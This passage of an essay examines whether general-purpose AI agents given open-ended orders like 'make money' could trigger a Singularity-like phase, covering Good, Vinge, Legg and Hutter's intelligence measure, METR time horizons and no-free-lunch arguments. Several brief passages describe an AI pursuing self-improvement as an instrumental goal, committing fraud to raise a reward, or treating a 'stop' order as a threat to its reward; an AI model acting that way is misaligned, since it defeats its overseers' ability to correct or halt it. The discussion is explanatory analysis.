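# Could machines that carry out open-ended orders bring about the Singularity?

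## What do "Singularity" and "self-accelerating technology" mean?

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical period of technological change so fast that human affairs could not go on as before. Writers disagree about what would cause it, whether it would take hours or decades, and whether it has already begun. In one proposal, somebody builds an artificial intelligence (AI) that can carry out an order as broad as "make money" or "find new physics" by working out its own strategy, and technology then advances faster than any human workforce could advance it. This proposal relies on the older idea that technology can speed up its own progress.

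### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, who died in 1957. The two had been friends for 25 years. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam's account of the conversation is a one-sentence paraphrase that gives no date and doesn't mention intelligent machines. It comes just after he describes von Neumann's worry that civilisation might one day stop valuing abstract science.

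The British statistician Irving John Good described the mechanism that most people now associate with the word "Singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. His argument leaves open how much better the new machine would be than the one that designed it, and how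 soon it would arrive.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "singularity" a proper name in a talk at a 1993 symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, described a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The cause would be the creation of minds greater than human ones, which he thought could happen in four ways: computers could "wake up", large networks could do so together with their users, people and computers could become very closely linked, or biological methods could improve the human brain. He based his case for speed on a comparison with animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them. People solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" experiments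 in their heads, and he argued that minds running such experiments much faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us.

Vinge also discussed the remark in the obituary and judged that von Neumann had been thinking only of "normal progress". For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. So by 1993 the word had an older sense, in which very fast technological change is enough, and Vinge's sense, in which the change has to come from minds that surpass ours.

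### Four meanings that people run together

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg found nine meanings of "Singularity" in the literature and noted that even Vinge's essay mixes several. Some concern the limits of prediction or a shift to new forms of social organisation. The four most relevant to machines that carry out open-ended orders all concern growth.

*Accelerating change* is exponential or faster growth in technology, with the economy and society changing alongside it. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil is its best-known proponent. The term covers such growth whatever its cause. For example, technology might advance faster simply because governments pay for more scientists every year. Exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, so even an economy that grows by three percent every year fits the description.

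The meaning *self-improving technology* does include a cause, which Sandberg words as "Better technology allows faster development of new and better technology". He credits this meaning to a 2006 talk by the computer scientist Gary Flake.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Good's idea of an *intelligence explosion* is runaway growth of machine intelligence through that process. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), an explosion depends on the pace of self-improvement increasing, and on the machine first reaching some critical level of skill at improving itself. If each round of improvement takes longer than the last, or yields less, there is recursive self-improvement but no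 explosion.

*Infinite progress* is the literal reading, in which the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg notes that few people, if any, think this plausible. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist sceptical of the whole subject, concedes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one and that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth.

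Mixing up these meanings causes errors on both sides. Enthusiasts conclude from charts of accelerating change that an intelligence explosion is coming, but Sandberg points out that long-run historical data probably cannot support or refute one, since such data can only reveal a process that is already under way. Critics dismiss every version because nothing physical becomes infinite. Sandberg answers by comparing theories of gravity, whose equations also produce infinities. Physicists take the infinity as a sign that the theory stops applying at that point, and they keep using it everywhere else.

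Some authors combine two of the meanings in one definition. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines the singularity as a scenario in which "self-accelerating technological advances cause infinite progress in finite time". A Singularity in this sense requires technology that speeds itself up, because the definition includes it. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that all careful accounts of a singularity in this century share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. By that standard, a burst of invention without superintelligence would not count, however intense it was. Eden traces the term to von Neumann, yet the von Neumann remark that Ulam recorded would not meet this standard.

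The word "singularity" was still ambiguous in 2026. In July, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". His own essay of a year earlier had been more careful, according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. It described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which Altman distinguished from an AI system that updates its own code with complete autonomy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of the chief executives who make such claims has defined the term, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. He meant that AI systems drastically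 increase the overall pace of science and technology, until people struggle to keep up (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). That is close to von Neumann's sense, with AI added as the cause. Much of Clark's claim is a forecast, however, since he expects the pace of science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years".

### Technology can speed itself up without AI

Self-accelerating technology is technology whose advances make the next advances come faster. AI is one candidate, but there are much simpler ones, such as the lathe, which cuts metal by turning it against a blade. A long screw moves the blade along, and any error in that screw shows up in everything the lathe cuts. A machinist who manages to make a slightly more accurate screw can fit it to the lathe, use it to cut an even more accurate one, and build a better lathe around that. Similarly, engineers design new computer chips with software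 that runs on older ones.

Such a loop is self-accelerating in the full sense only if each improvement also shortens the wait for the next. If a better lathe merely makes a still better one possible, quality rises, perhaps at an even pace. Even when progress does speed up, the acceleration can fade, because each further gain in precision is harder to achieve than the last. In growth equations, which effect prevails depends on fairly small differences in how strongly each advance contributes to the next.

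A self-accelerating loop does not need a thinking machine. Flake (2006), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the imminent internet singularity*, proposed what he called a more modest version of Vinge's idea, "a virtuous cycle" of people, data and tools. More people can contribute to a common pool online. Analysing the data in that pool creates new value, which makes individuals more capable, so they contribute more. Online work also avoids many of the things that slow work in the physical world, such as the cost of starting a firm, so each cycle takes less time. Self-acceleration comes in degrees, and twenty years later it is fair to say that this cycle existed but did not produce a Singularity.

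Vinge himself described how the loop in computing might stall. If nobody could automate the design work behind better hardware, he wrote, performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have some very powerful machines but no way to improve them further. He thought this would look like a golden age, and also like an end of progress.

### Why a weaker notion is more useful

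If the Singularity is defined as requiring something to become infinite, it almost certainly cannot happen. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. He adds that this matters less than it seems, because present computers are so far from physical limits that progress could transform the planet long before reaching them. Defining the Singularity as requiring superintelligence or self-improvement would settle by definition whether either is necessary, when that should depend on evidence.

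The term *Singularity-like phase* avoids both problems. It means a period in which technology or output grows at least ten times faster than in recent decades, whether or not any quantity tends to infinity. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30 percent, it doubles in under three years and grows roughly twentyfold in the twelve years a child spends at school. Human affairs might conceivably go on as before through such growth, but we would need an explanation of how.

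The choice of ten is somewhat arbitrary, and someone could reasonably prefer five or fifty, but it has some basis in history. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg summarises, fitted the long-run growth of the human economy with three successive modes: hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. The estimates are rough, and a later Hanson article, which Hutter quotes, gives fifteen years for the industrial era. On either figure, the move from farming to industry multiplied the growth rate by well over ten. In Hanson's separate model of an economy with machine intelligence, growth also rises at least tenfold, with output doubling in months. A tenfold rise would therefore be a large break with recent experience, though modest compared with the two earlier transitions.

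The weaker notion has drawbacks. Economists publish figures for output, but technology has no agreed yardstick, so a judgement that it is moving ten times faster will always be looser. Vinge would probably not accept the result as a Singularity, because tenfold growth without superhuman minds is just the glut of riches he set aside. The definition is still useful for asking what superhuman or self-improving machines add, because it does not mention them.

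### The machine that takes orders

A *general-purpose instruction-following machine* takes an order in ordinary language, in any field, and plans and carries out the work itself. The hard cases are *open-ended orders*, which give an aim but no method or natural end point. "Book a train to Leeds" is finished once the ticket is booked. "Make money" leaves the machine to choose a business, a market and a strategy, and no sum of money completes it. "Find new physics" is open-ended in another way, because nobody can say beforehand what a successful answer would look like.

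The idea is about as old as that of the intelligence explosion, and early writers tended to present the two together. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a good enough machine existed, people could have it design a better one, and that "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". He thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Vinge imagined "a willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, able to satisfy every safe wish ("whatever that means", he added). He did not expect to see one, because he thought that rules strict enough to keep it obedient would make it less able than unrestricted machines, which competition would favour.

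Good's sentence about handing over the problems of science does not depend on his sentence about machines designing machines. Suppose a company built a machine that could carry out any order as well as a capable human professional, and no later model was ever better. The company could still run a million copies day and night on physics, medicine and engineering, and technology might advance very quickly. Conversely, a program that only improved chip-design software, including itself, would be self-improving but could not follow an order to run a shop.

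The step in Good's argument about the design of machines links the two. A machine that can carry out orders in *any* field can carry out orders in AI research, including an order to build its own successor. It might also start on that without being told, since the *AGI Safety Literature Review* counts self-improvement among the goals that would be useful to almost any such system, whatever its final aim. So it would be surprising if general-purpose machines existed and nobody ever used them to improve AI. It is unclear how much those improvements would matter compared with the work the machines could already do.

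Two questions remain. The first is whether machines that can carry out open-ended orders are plausible. The second is whether such machines must also improve themselves for a Singularity-like phase to follow, or whether it would be enough to have very many of them and keep them busy.

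## What must a machine do to carry out an order such as "make money"?

A general-purpose machine that follows instructions would have to meet five conditions that set it apart from the automation people already use. Whether such a machine is plausible depends on whether it could meet them.

1. It works in any field. The machine that takes an order about money can also take one about physics or drains, and nobody rebuilds it in between.
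2. It accepts an aim without a method.
3. It devises its own strategy, which includes noticing that its first idea was a bad one.
4. It executes the strategy in the world. It places the orders and answers the customers itself.
5. It needs no further human input once it has the order.

Many existing systems meet some of these requirements. A high-frequency trading program trades all day without human approval, but it can only follow the strategy its programmers wrote. A chatbot can write a plan for almost any kind of business, but the user has to carry it out.

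Taken literally, "any field" is too strict a requirement, because no human meets it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more sensible bar for human-level artificial general intelligence, which is roughly the ability of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The median person is not very good at making money from a new business, and a machine at that level presumably would not be either.

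"No further human input" means no further input from the people who built the machine or gave it the order. The machine can still deal with customers, suppliers and a hired accountant, and if it pays a courier out of its budget, it is carrying out its own strategy. If its developer restarts it after a crash and tells it to stop buying umbrellas, that counts as human input.

### The working cycle, with $10,000

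Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes autonomy as the ability to perceive, judge and decide how to act in a repeating cycle without human instruction. A machine given an open-ended order must also decide what the order means before it starts and, eventually, whether it has finished. The order "turn $10,000 into as much as you can in a year" is somewhat easier than "make money" because it sets a budget and a deadline.

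1. *Interpret the order.* "As much as you can" could mean the highest average result, or the best result that doesn't risk losing everything. A gamble that pays $150,000 one time in ten, and otherwise nothing, is worth $15,000 on average. A dull business that reliably ends the year with $13,000 is worth less by that measure, but most owners would probably pick it. The machine has to guess what this owner would pick. It also has to decide whether taxes count, whether it may borrow, and which legal but unpleasant trades to avoid. (Bad guesses at this step are behind many of the dangers of open-ended orders.)
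2. *Model the situation.* The machine takes stock of its cash, time, skills and permissions, and of its own running costs, which can be large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at list prices. At that rate the $10,000 would run out in just over four days.
3. *Generate strategies.* Candidates might include an index fund, reselling second-hand goods, writing software for small firms, or a paid newsletter. Obvious ideas have a particular weakness here, because other copies of the same machine with the same order will have them too.
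4. *Choose one.* The machine weighs likely return, risk and the wait before any money comes in. It also decides how much to spend on finding out. Three trials at $500 each use up 15 percent of the capital and may save the rest.
5. *Act.* It builds the website, buys stock, sets prices and replies to customers. Some mistakes at this step are permanent, since money spent on unsellable stock doesn't come back.
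6. *Observe.* It collects sales, refunds and complaints and works out what they mean. This is harder than it sounds. A shop that sells to one visitor in fifty will still see no sales at all from its first forty visitors nearly half the time.
7. *Revise.* It changes the price, drops the product, or goes back and reconsiders what the owner meant. The awkward decision is how long to persist with something that has not worked yet.
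8. *Decide when to stop.* Here the calendar helps. The machine has to sell its remaining stock before the year is out and hand over the money. A bare "make money" supplies no date, so the machine must pick a stopping point, ask for one (which breaks the condition of no further input), or go on indefinitely.

The same steps apply to the order "find new physics", but different steps are hardest. Interpreting the order is hard because nobody can describe a successful answer beforehand, and observation may require an instrument that takes ten years to build.

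A machine ordered to make money may rely on human help that is easy to overlook. Software generally can't own property or sign a contract in its own name, so some person or company holds the bank account, accepts the selling platform's terms and answers for the debts. Somebody also supplies the starting capital. An account with years of good reviews is a form of capital too, though people may not think to count it. People may also catch the machine's errors, as when an engineer sees that it is about to order 4,000 lampshades instead of 40 and cancels the order. Selection is the hardest kind of help to spot. If somebody runs fifty copies with different strategies and reports only the best result, that person has helped choose the strategy.

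Some of this help should not count against the machine, since human entrepreneurs also get their accounts and capital from other people. A reasonable test is whether the help includes information about what to do. Opening a bank account provides almost none, while cancelling the lampshades provides a great deal. How often the machine needs help also matters. A million machines that each needed an owner's signature once a year would hardly strain the human workforce, but if each needed someone to fix its mistakes every day, the number of people available would limit how much work the machines could do.

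### Where self-improvement and desire come in

The eight steps do not require the machine to improve itself. When it revises, it changes its plan and notes, but the underlying system stays the same. Takahashi therefore lists limits on autonomy and limits on a machine's ability to improve its own structure as separate constraints, and a system could overcome either without the other.

Takahashi also raises the possibility that engineers may be unable to design a machine with human-like versatility directly, but able to design one that improves its own structure until it has that versatility. Such a machine would have used self-improvement to become versatile, but running the shop would still not involve it.

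Some cases are borderline. Halfway through the year, the machine might write a small program that sets prices, and earn more with it. The program would help the machine as a spreadsheet helps a shopkeeper, but it would not create a more capable AI system. The machine might also start doing AI research without being told to, though $10,000 would buy very little of it.

A better objection is that a machine with fixed abilities may fail before the year is over. It would have to learn new skills along the way and use what it learned in March to make decisions in November. Genewein and colleagues name continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the clear practical limitations of today's models. These are serious gaps, but closing them takes the ordinary kind of learning a new employee does, which need not make later learning any faster.

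The machine also does not need desires. It needs some representation of the aim and some way to rank possible actions by how well they serve it. A chess program ranks moves by how likely they are to win, though few people think it cares about winning. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as the claim that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. If that is right, a very capable machine could work towards whatever aim an order supplies. But the thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so it does not show that a particular training method will produce a machine that reliably takes its aims from its owner.

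### A mathematical measure of general ability

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to make "able to pursue any aim, anywhere" exact. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

where π is the agent and Υ is its score. An environment is a world together with a rule that hands out rewards in it, and the sum takes in every environment that a computer program could simulate. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in one environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so it measures how complicated the environment is.

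The term with K sets the weight of each environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight. Simple environments therefore count for more individually, though complicated ones are far more numerous. A program that plays perfect chess and fails at everything else scores almost nothing, because chess is one term in an infinite sum. An agent that does moderately well in nearly every environment scores much higher.

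Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it treats every computable world and reward rule as a hypothesis and considers simpler ones more probable. It updates those probabilities as evidence comes in and plans the actions it expects to bring the most reward in the long run. It explores only where exploring looks useful. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K (Kolmogorov complexity, the measure of simplicity) in general. The known brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computing power for each modest gain. The formula defines general ability precisely, but nobody can use it to score an actual machine.

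AIXI is also a poor model of a machine that takes orders. In Legg and Hutter's setting, the agent receives a reward after each action and tries to make the total as large as possible. It can start without knowing what the rewards are for. A person who gives an order supplies one sentence, usually with no rewards to follow, and the machine has to work out what would count as success from that sentence and its knowledge of people.

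If a machine's reward is the bank balance, anything that raises the balance is rewarded, including fraud. An order such as "make money" only partly describes what the speaker wants, and the speaker can amend or withdraw it. A machine that follows instructions treats "stop, I've changed my mind" as another instruction, but the same words threaten the future reward of a machine whose fixed goal is to maximise the bank balance.

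The measure already includes obedience, since one possible rule rewards the agent whenever the person who gave the order is satisfied. An agent with a high enough score would do well under that rule too, but somebody still has to supply it. The bank balance is a tolerable basis for the reward when the order is "make money", but it is hard to think of one for "find new physics".

AI companies currently mix the two approaches. They train models with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning, and customers then give the finished models orders in words. Rewards work best where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as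 choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

### Tools, oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted possible advanced AI systems into four types according to what they do with a request.

| Type | What it does | What it does with "make money" |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Performs a function for a user and pursues no goal | Calculates the most profitable price for a product |
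| Oracle | Answers questions | Recommends a business plan |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next one | Runs a business up to some end point, then stops |
| Sovereign | Acts on a broad, lasting mandate without waiting for commands | Keeps making money indefinitely |

A machine that takes orders sounds like a genie, which pauses after each job, rather than a sovereign, which keeps acting. "Turn $10,000 into as much as you can in a year" has an end, so the machine can still pause when the year is over. "Make money" has no end, so a machine that carries it out becomes something close to a sovereign unless it sets an end point itself.

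In 2012 a dispute began over whether anybody needs to build more than a tool. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about AI had overlooked an obvious design. Google Maps is far better than its users at planning routes, but it only displays the route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that very capable AI could work the same way. For our $10,000, such a system would list ten strategies and their risks, and the owner would choose one and carry it out. The safety argument is that a person sees each recommendation before anything happens.

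The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that tools tend to become agents, for two reasons. First, a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so a firm that removes the person will beat a firm that doesn't, as has already happened in fast financial trading. Second, an agent can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and what to compute next, so it learns more from the same resources than a system that takes whatever a user feeds it. If that is right, the best tool would include an agent.

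Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disagreed with part of this. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports his view that AI tools could take over more and more of AI research until the whole process became superhumanly intelligent, with no goal-pursuing agent involved. Technology would then accelerate itself without any machine that takes open-ended orders. However, the review also notes that a system of specialised tools may acquire the properties of an agent even if none of its parts has them.

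By late 2026 commercial practice had largely borne out the argument from competition. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were each running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. Few people could manage that while approving every step. But the researchers still chose most of the directions themselves, and some complained that agents lack "research taste". So the human chooser Karnofsky describes still made the large decisions, but no longer most of the small ones. Gwern's argument about learning is harder to test with figures like these.

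### How the agents of 2026 run the cycle

Current agents are built around a language model, a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to follow instructions. By itself, the model only produces text, so it is what Bostrom calls an oracle. A surrounding program, often called a scaffold, turns it into an agent.

The scaffold sends the model the order and a list of the tools it may use, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. The model writes some reasoning and then a request, for example to search for wholesale prices. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record of the run, and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the run reaches a limit on time or text. All eight steps of the cycle go through this loop. There is usually no separate component for strategy, and the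 model interprets the order in the first text it writes.

A model can take in only so much text at once, and the record of a year of shopkeeping would exceed any such limit. The scaffold therefore condenses older parts of the record, or the model writes notes to files and rereads them later. Whatever the notes leave out is lost, which is one reason agents can repeat a mistake they have already corrected.

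Agents also work in teams. A lead agent divides the order into parts, hands them to other agents (often copies of the same model) and assembles the results. Genewein and colleagues point out that running more copies does not make any single one more intelligent, though it could be enough to staff large organisations of digital workers. They also see a loose resemblance between this design and AIXI, which also combines a general predictor with a planner. They consider it an open question how far current scaffolds or training achieve the planning part.

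### How much work can an agent do unattended?

The most widely used gauge comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

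METR (2026) describes an agent's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the agent can replace with a 50 percent success rate. The name misleads many readers, because an agent with a two-hour horizon does not work for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does the agent have a 50 percent chance of success on every task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

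Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached about 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from roughly one hour in March 2025. Long horizons are difficult to measure. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, but METR had actual human times for only five of those 31. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

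A person working full-time on the $10,000 order would put in about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes a little over six doublings, or about 22 months at the current pace, which would mean autumn 2028. I wouldn't rely on that date, since it assumes that the trend holds and that running a business resembles METR's tasks. The comparison is also too demanding in one respect, because METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and much of running a shop consists of short jobs that barely depend on one another. Only the work that connects them, mainly setting and revising strategy, lasts the whole year.

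METR's benchmark is too lenient in other respects. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones: a computer scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and in few is a single mistake a serious setback. Making money with a fixed budget differs from the benchmark tasks in all four ways. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace a large share of knowledge workers. That seems too strong, because success on real work has been rising too. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, though the company cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over.

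Those OpenAI figures do suggest a much shorter horizon on real work, closer to a couple of hours than 27. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the comparison at 80 percent reliability. He estimates that agents manage real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's measure predict tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR's timings explain some of the gap, because its testers are new to each project and someone who already knew it would finish sooner. Naam allows up to a factor of ten for this, which leaves a gap of three or four times.

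METR's November update also included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A machine given the $10,000 order needs similar judgment to choose a strategy and to decide whether a disappointing month means anything.

An agent's reliability matters at least as much as the length of the tasks it can do. If a plan needs twenty tasks in a row, each with an 80 percent chance of success, and any failure ruins it, the plan will work about once in 87 attempts. An agent that notices and repairs most of its failures will do far better. If it could repair them as fast as it made them, its time horizon would have no upper limit, even without an intelligence explosion. Experiments can measure how often agents recover from failures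 when real money is at stake.

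## Could a general-purpose machine be impossible in principle?

Experiments with real money would be pointless if no machine could ever carry out an open-ended order. Several critics have argued for something close to that. Their arguments have to rule out every machine anybody could build, however much time and money the builders spent. Often they show only that the machine would be slow (it needs thirty years to build a business that a person builds in three), expensive (it costs more to run than it earns) or unreliable (it succeeds one time in fifty). Any of these problems could delay or prevent a Singularity-like phase, but engineers can work on them, which would be futile if the machine were impossible in principle.

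### Is all intelligence specialised?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who wrote the Keras software library, published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). One of Chollet's arguments would count against any general-purpose machine, whether or not it improved itself:

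1. No problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems.
2. A generally intelligent system would have to do well across all possible problems.
3. So no system is generally intelligent. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human at being a human.

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the claim about random guessing by showing that any two search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. For example, if each of three drawers either holds a coin or is empty, there are eight possible patterns. Someone who may open two drawers to look for a coin can choose any two, because each pair is empty in exactly two of the eight patterns. Rules such as "if the first drawer is empty, skip the second" don't help, since opening the first drawer gives no information about the others.

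Suppose coins tend to lie together, so that two patterns never occur: a coin in only the middle drawer, and coins in only the two end drawers. Six patterns remain. Opening the two end drawers finds a coin in five of them, while opening two neighbouring drawers finds a coin in only four, so a little regularity is enough to make one method better than another.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of problems. The problems must all be equally likely, and shuffling the scores among any problem's possible solutions must always give another problem in the set. They argue that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

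The impossibility argument wrongly assumes that a general system must do well on *all* possible problems. If every problem were equally likely, experience would be useless. MIRI gives the example of a coin that has come up heads a thousand times in a row. Someone who considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely must still put the chance of another head at 50 percent. People could not learn anything in such a world either, but they do learn, so an argument that would rule out human beings along with machines must be mistaken.

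Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a tool for proving other results, not as a claim about the real world. He warns that knowing the world has *some* structure doesn't tell anyone which method fits it. In one of his examples, a scientist who always adopts whichever method did worst in testing does as well, over all possible problems, as a colleague who adopts the best. Critics reply that the world is regular, and Wolpert asks what justifies that belief. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who objects that people who consider all possible worlds equally likely are themselves "a priori certain that the world is irregular". Philosophers have argued since David Hume about what justifies believing in a regular world, but nobody picks the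 method that tested worst, so the question matters less to anyone deciding whether to build a machine.

Whether a general-purpose machine is possible depends on whether different fields share enough structure for one method to work in all of them. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged the numbers into pictures, and fed them to neural networks designed for recognising images. The networks still learned, even though the "pictures" had no spatial meaning. Goldblum and colleagues also found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, assigned much higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and that untrained networks also favoured simple sequences. Their explanation is that real data are far simpler than random data, in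 the sense that a short program can reproduce them, and that neural networks tend towards simple answers. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) shows mathematically that some methods beat random search if simpler problems are treated as more probable, much as they are in Legg and Hutter's formula.

### Would specialists beat a generalist anyway?

A newer argument for specialisation does not assume that all problems are equally likely. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that, because resources are limited, a system that devotes all its capacity to one task should beat one that spreads the same capacity over many, and that users will drop the weaker system. Their model case is AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins. They also doubt that people are general. Magnus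 Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary chess program, and we call him good only because we compare him with other people.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of those, so people can do only a small fraction of the possible tasks. Both sides can be right, since "make money" and "find new physics" are well within the range of tasks people can do.

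The economic half of the argument still holds, but it concerns expense rather than possibility. A specialist will probably predict how proteins fold better and more cheaply than a generalist. But a machine with $10,000 to invest mostly has to decide which skills its business needs, and it can then rent specialists that have them. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for systems that route each task to a specialised part. They also propose that the field aim instead for a system that can adapt until it exceeds humans at any task humans can do. Such a system would effectively be a general-purpose machine.

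One of their arguments is that a language model's errors grow exponentially with the length of its output, because it writes piece by piece. As with the plan of twenty tasks in a row, that holds only if later steps never repair earlier ones. Agents that METR found could complete a day's work half the time must be repairing many of their mistakes.

Some of the best evidence on specialisation comes from Chollet's own ARC-AGI puzzles, which test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, places an agent in a small game without telling it the rules or the goal. People who had never seen the games solved all 135 of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that in March 2026 every leading model scored below 1 percent. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1 percent on a game for which people had hand-built a scaffold, and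 zero on an unfamiliar game. That looks very much like the specialisation Chollet described in 2017.

Chollet said that any rapid improvement on the ARC-AGI-3 test would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model had scored 62.7 percent by September. The score penalises wasted moves heavily, so an agent that needs ten times as many moves as a competent human gets 1 percent. If Astra had been equally efficient throughout, 62.7 percent would mean about a quarter more moves than the human. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 percent in December, but only with a special test set-up. A sceptic should ask how much human help that set-up contained. The games are also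 tiny and give feedback after every move, unlike a business or a physics experiment. Still, it has become hard to maintain that machines can handle only the problems their builders prepared them for.

### What follows from the fact that nobody can run AIXI?

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is the clearest example of a fully general machine. No computer can run it, but that does not prove that all general machines are impossible to build.

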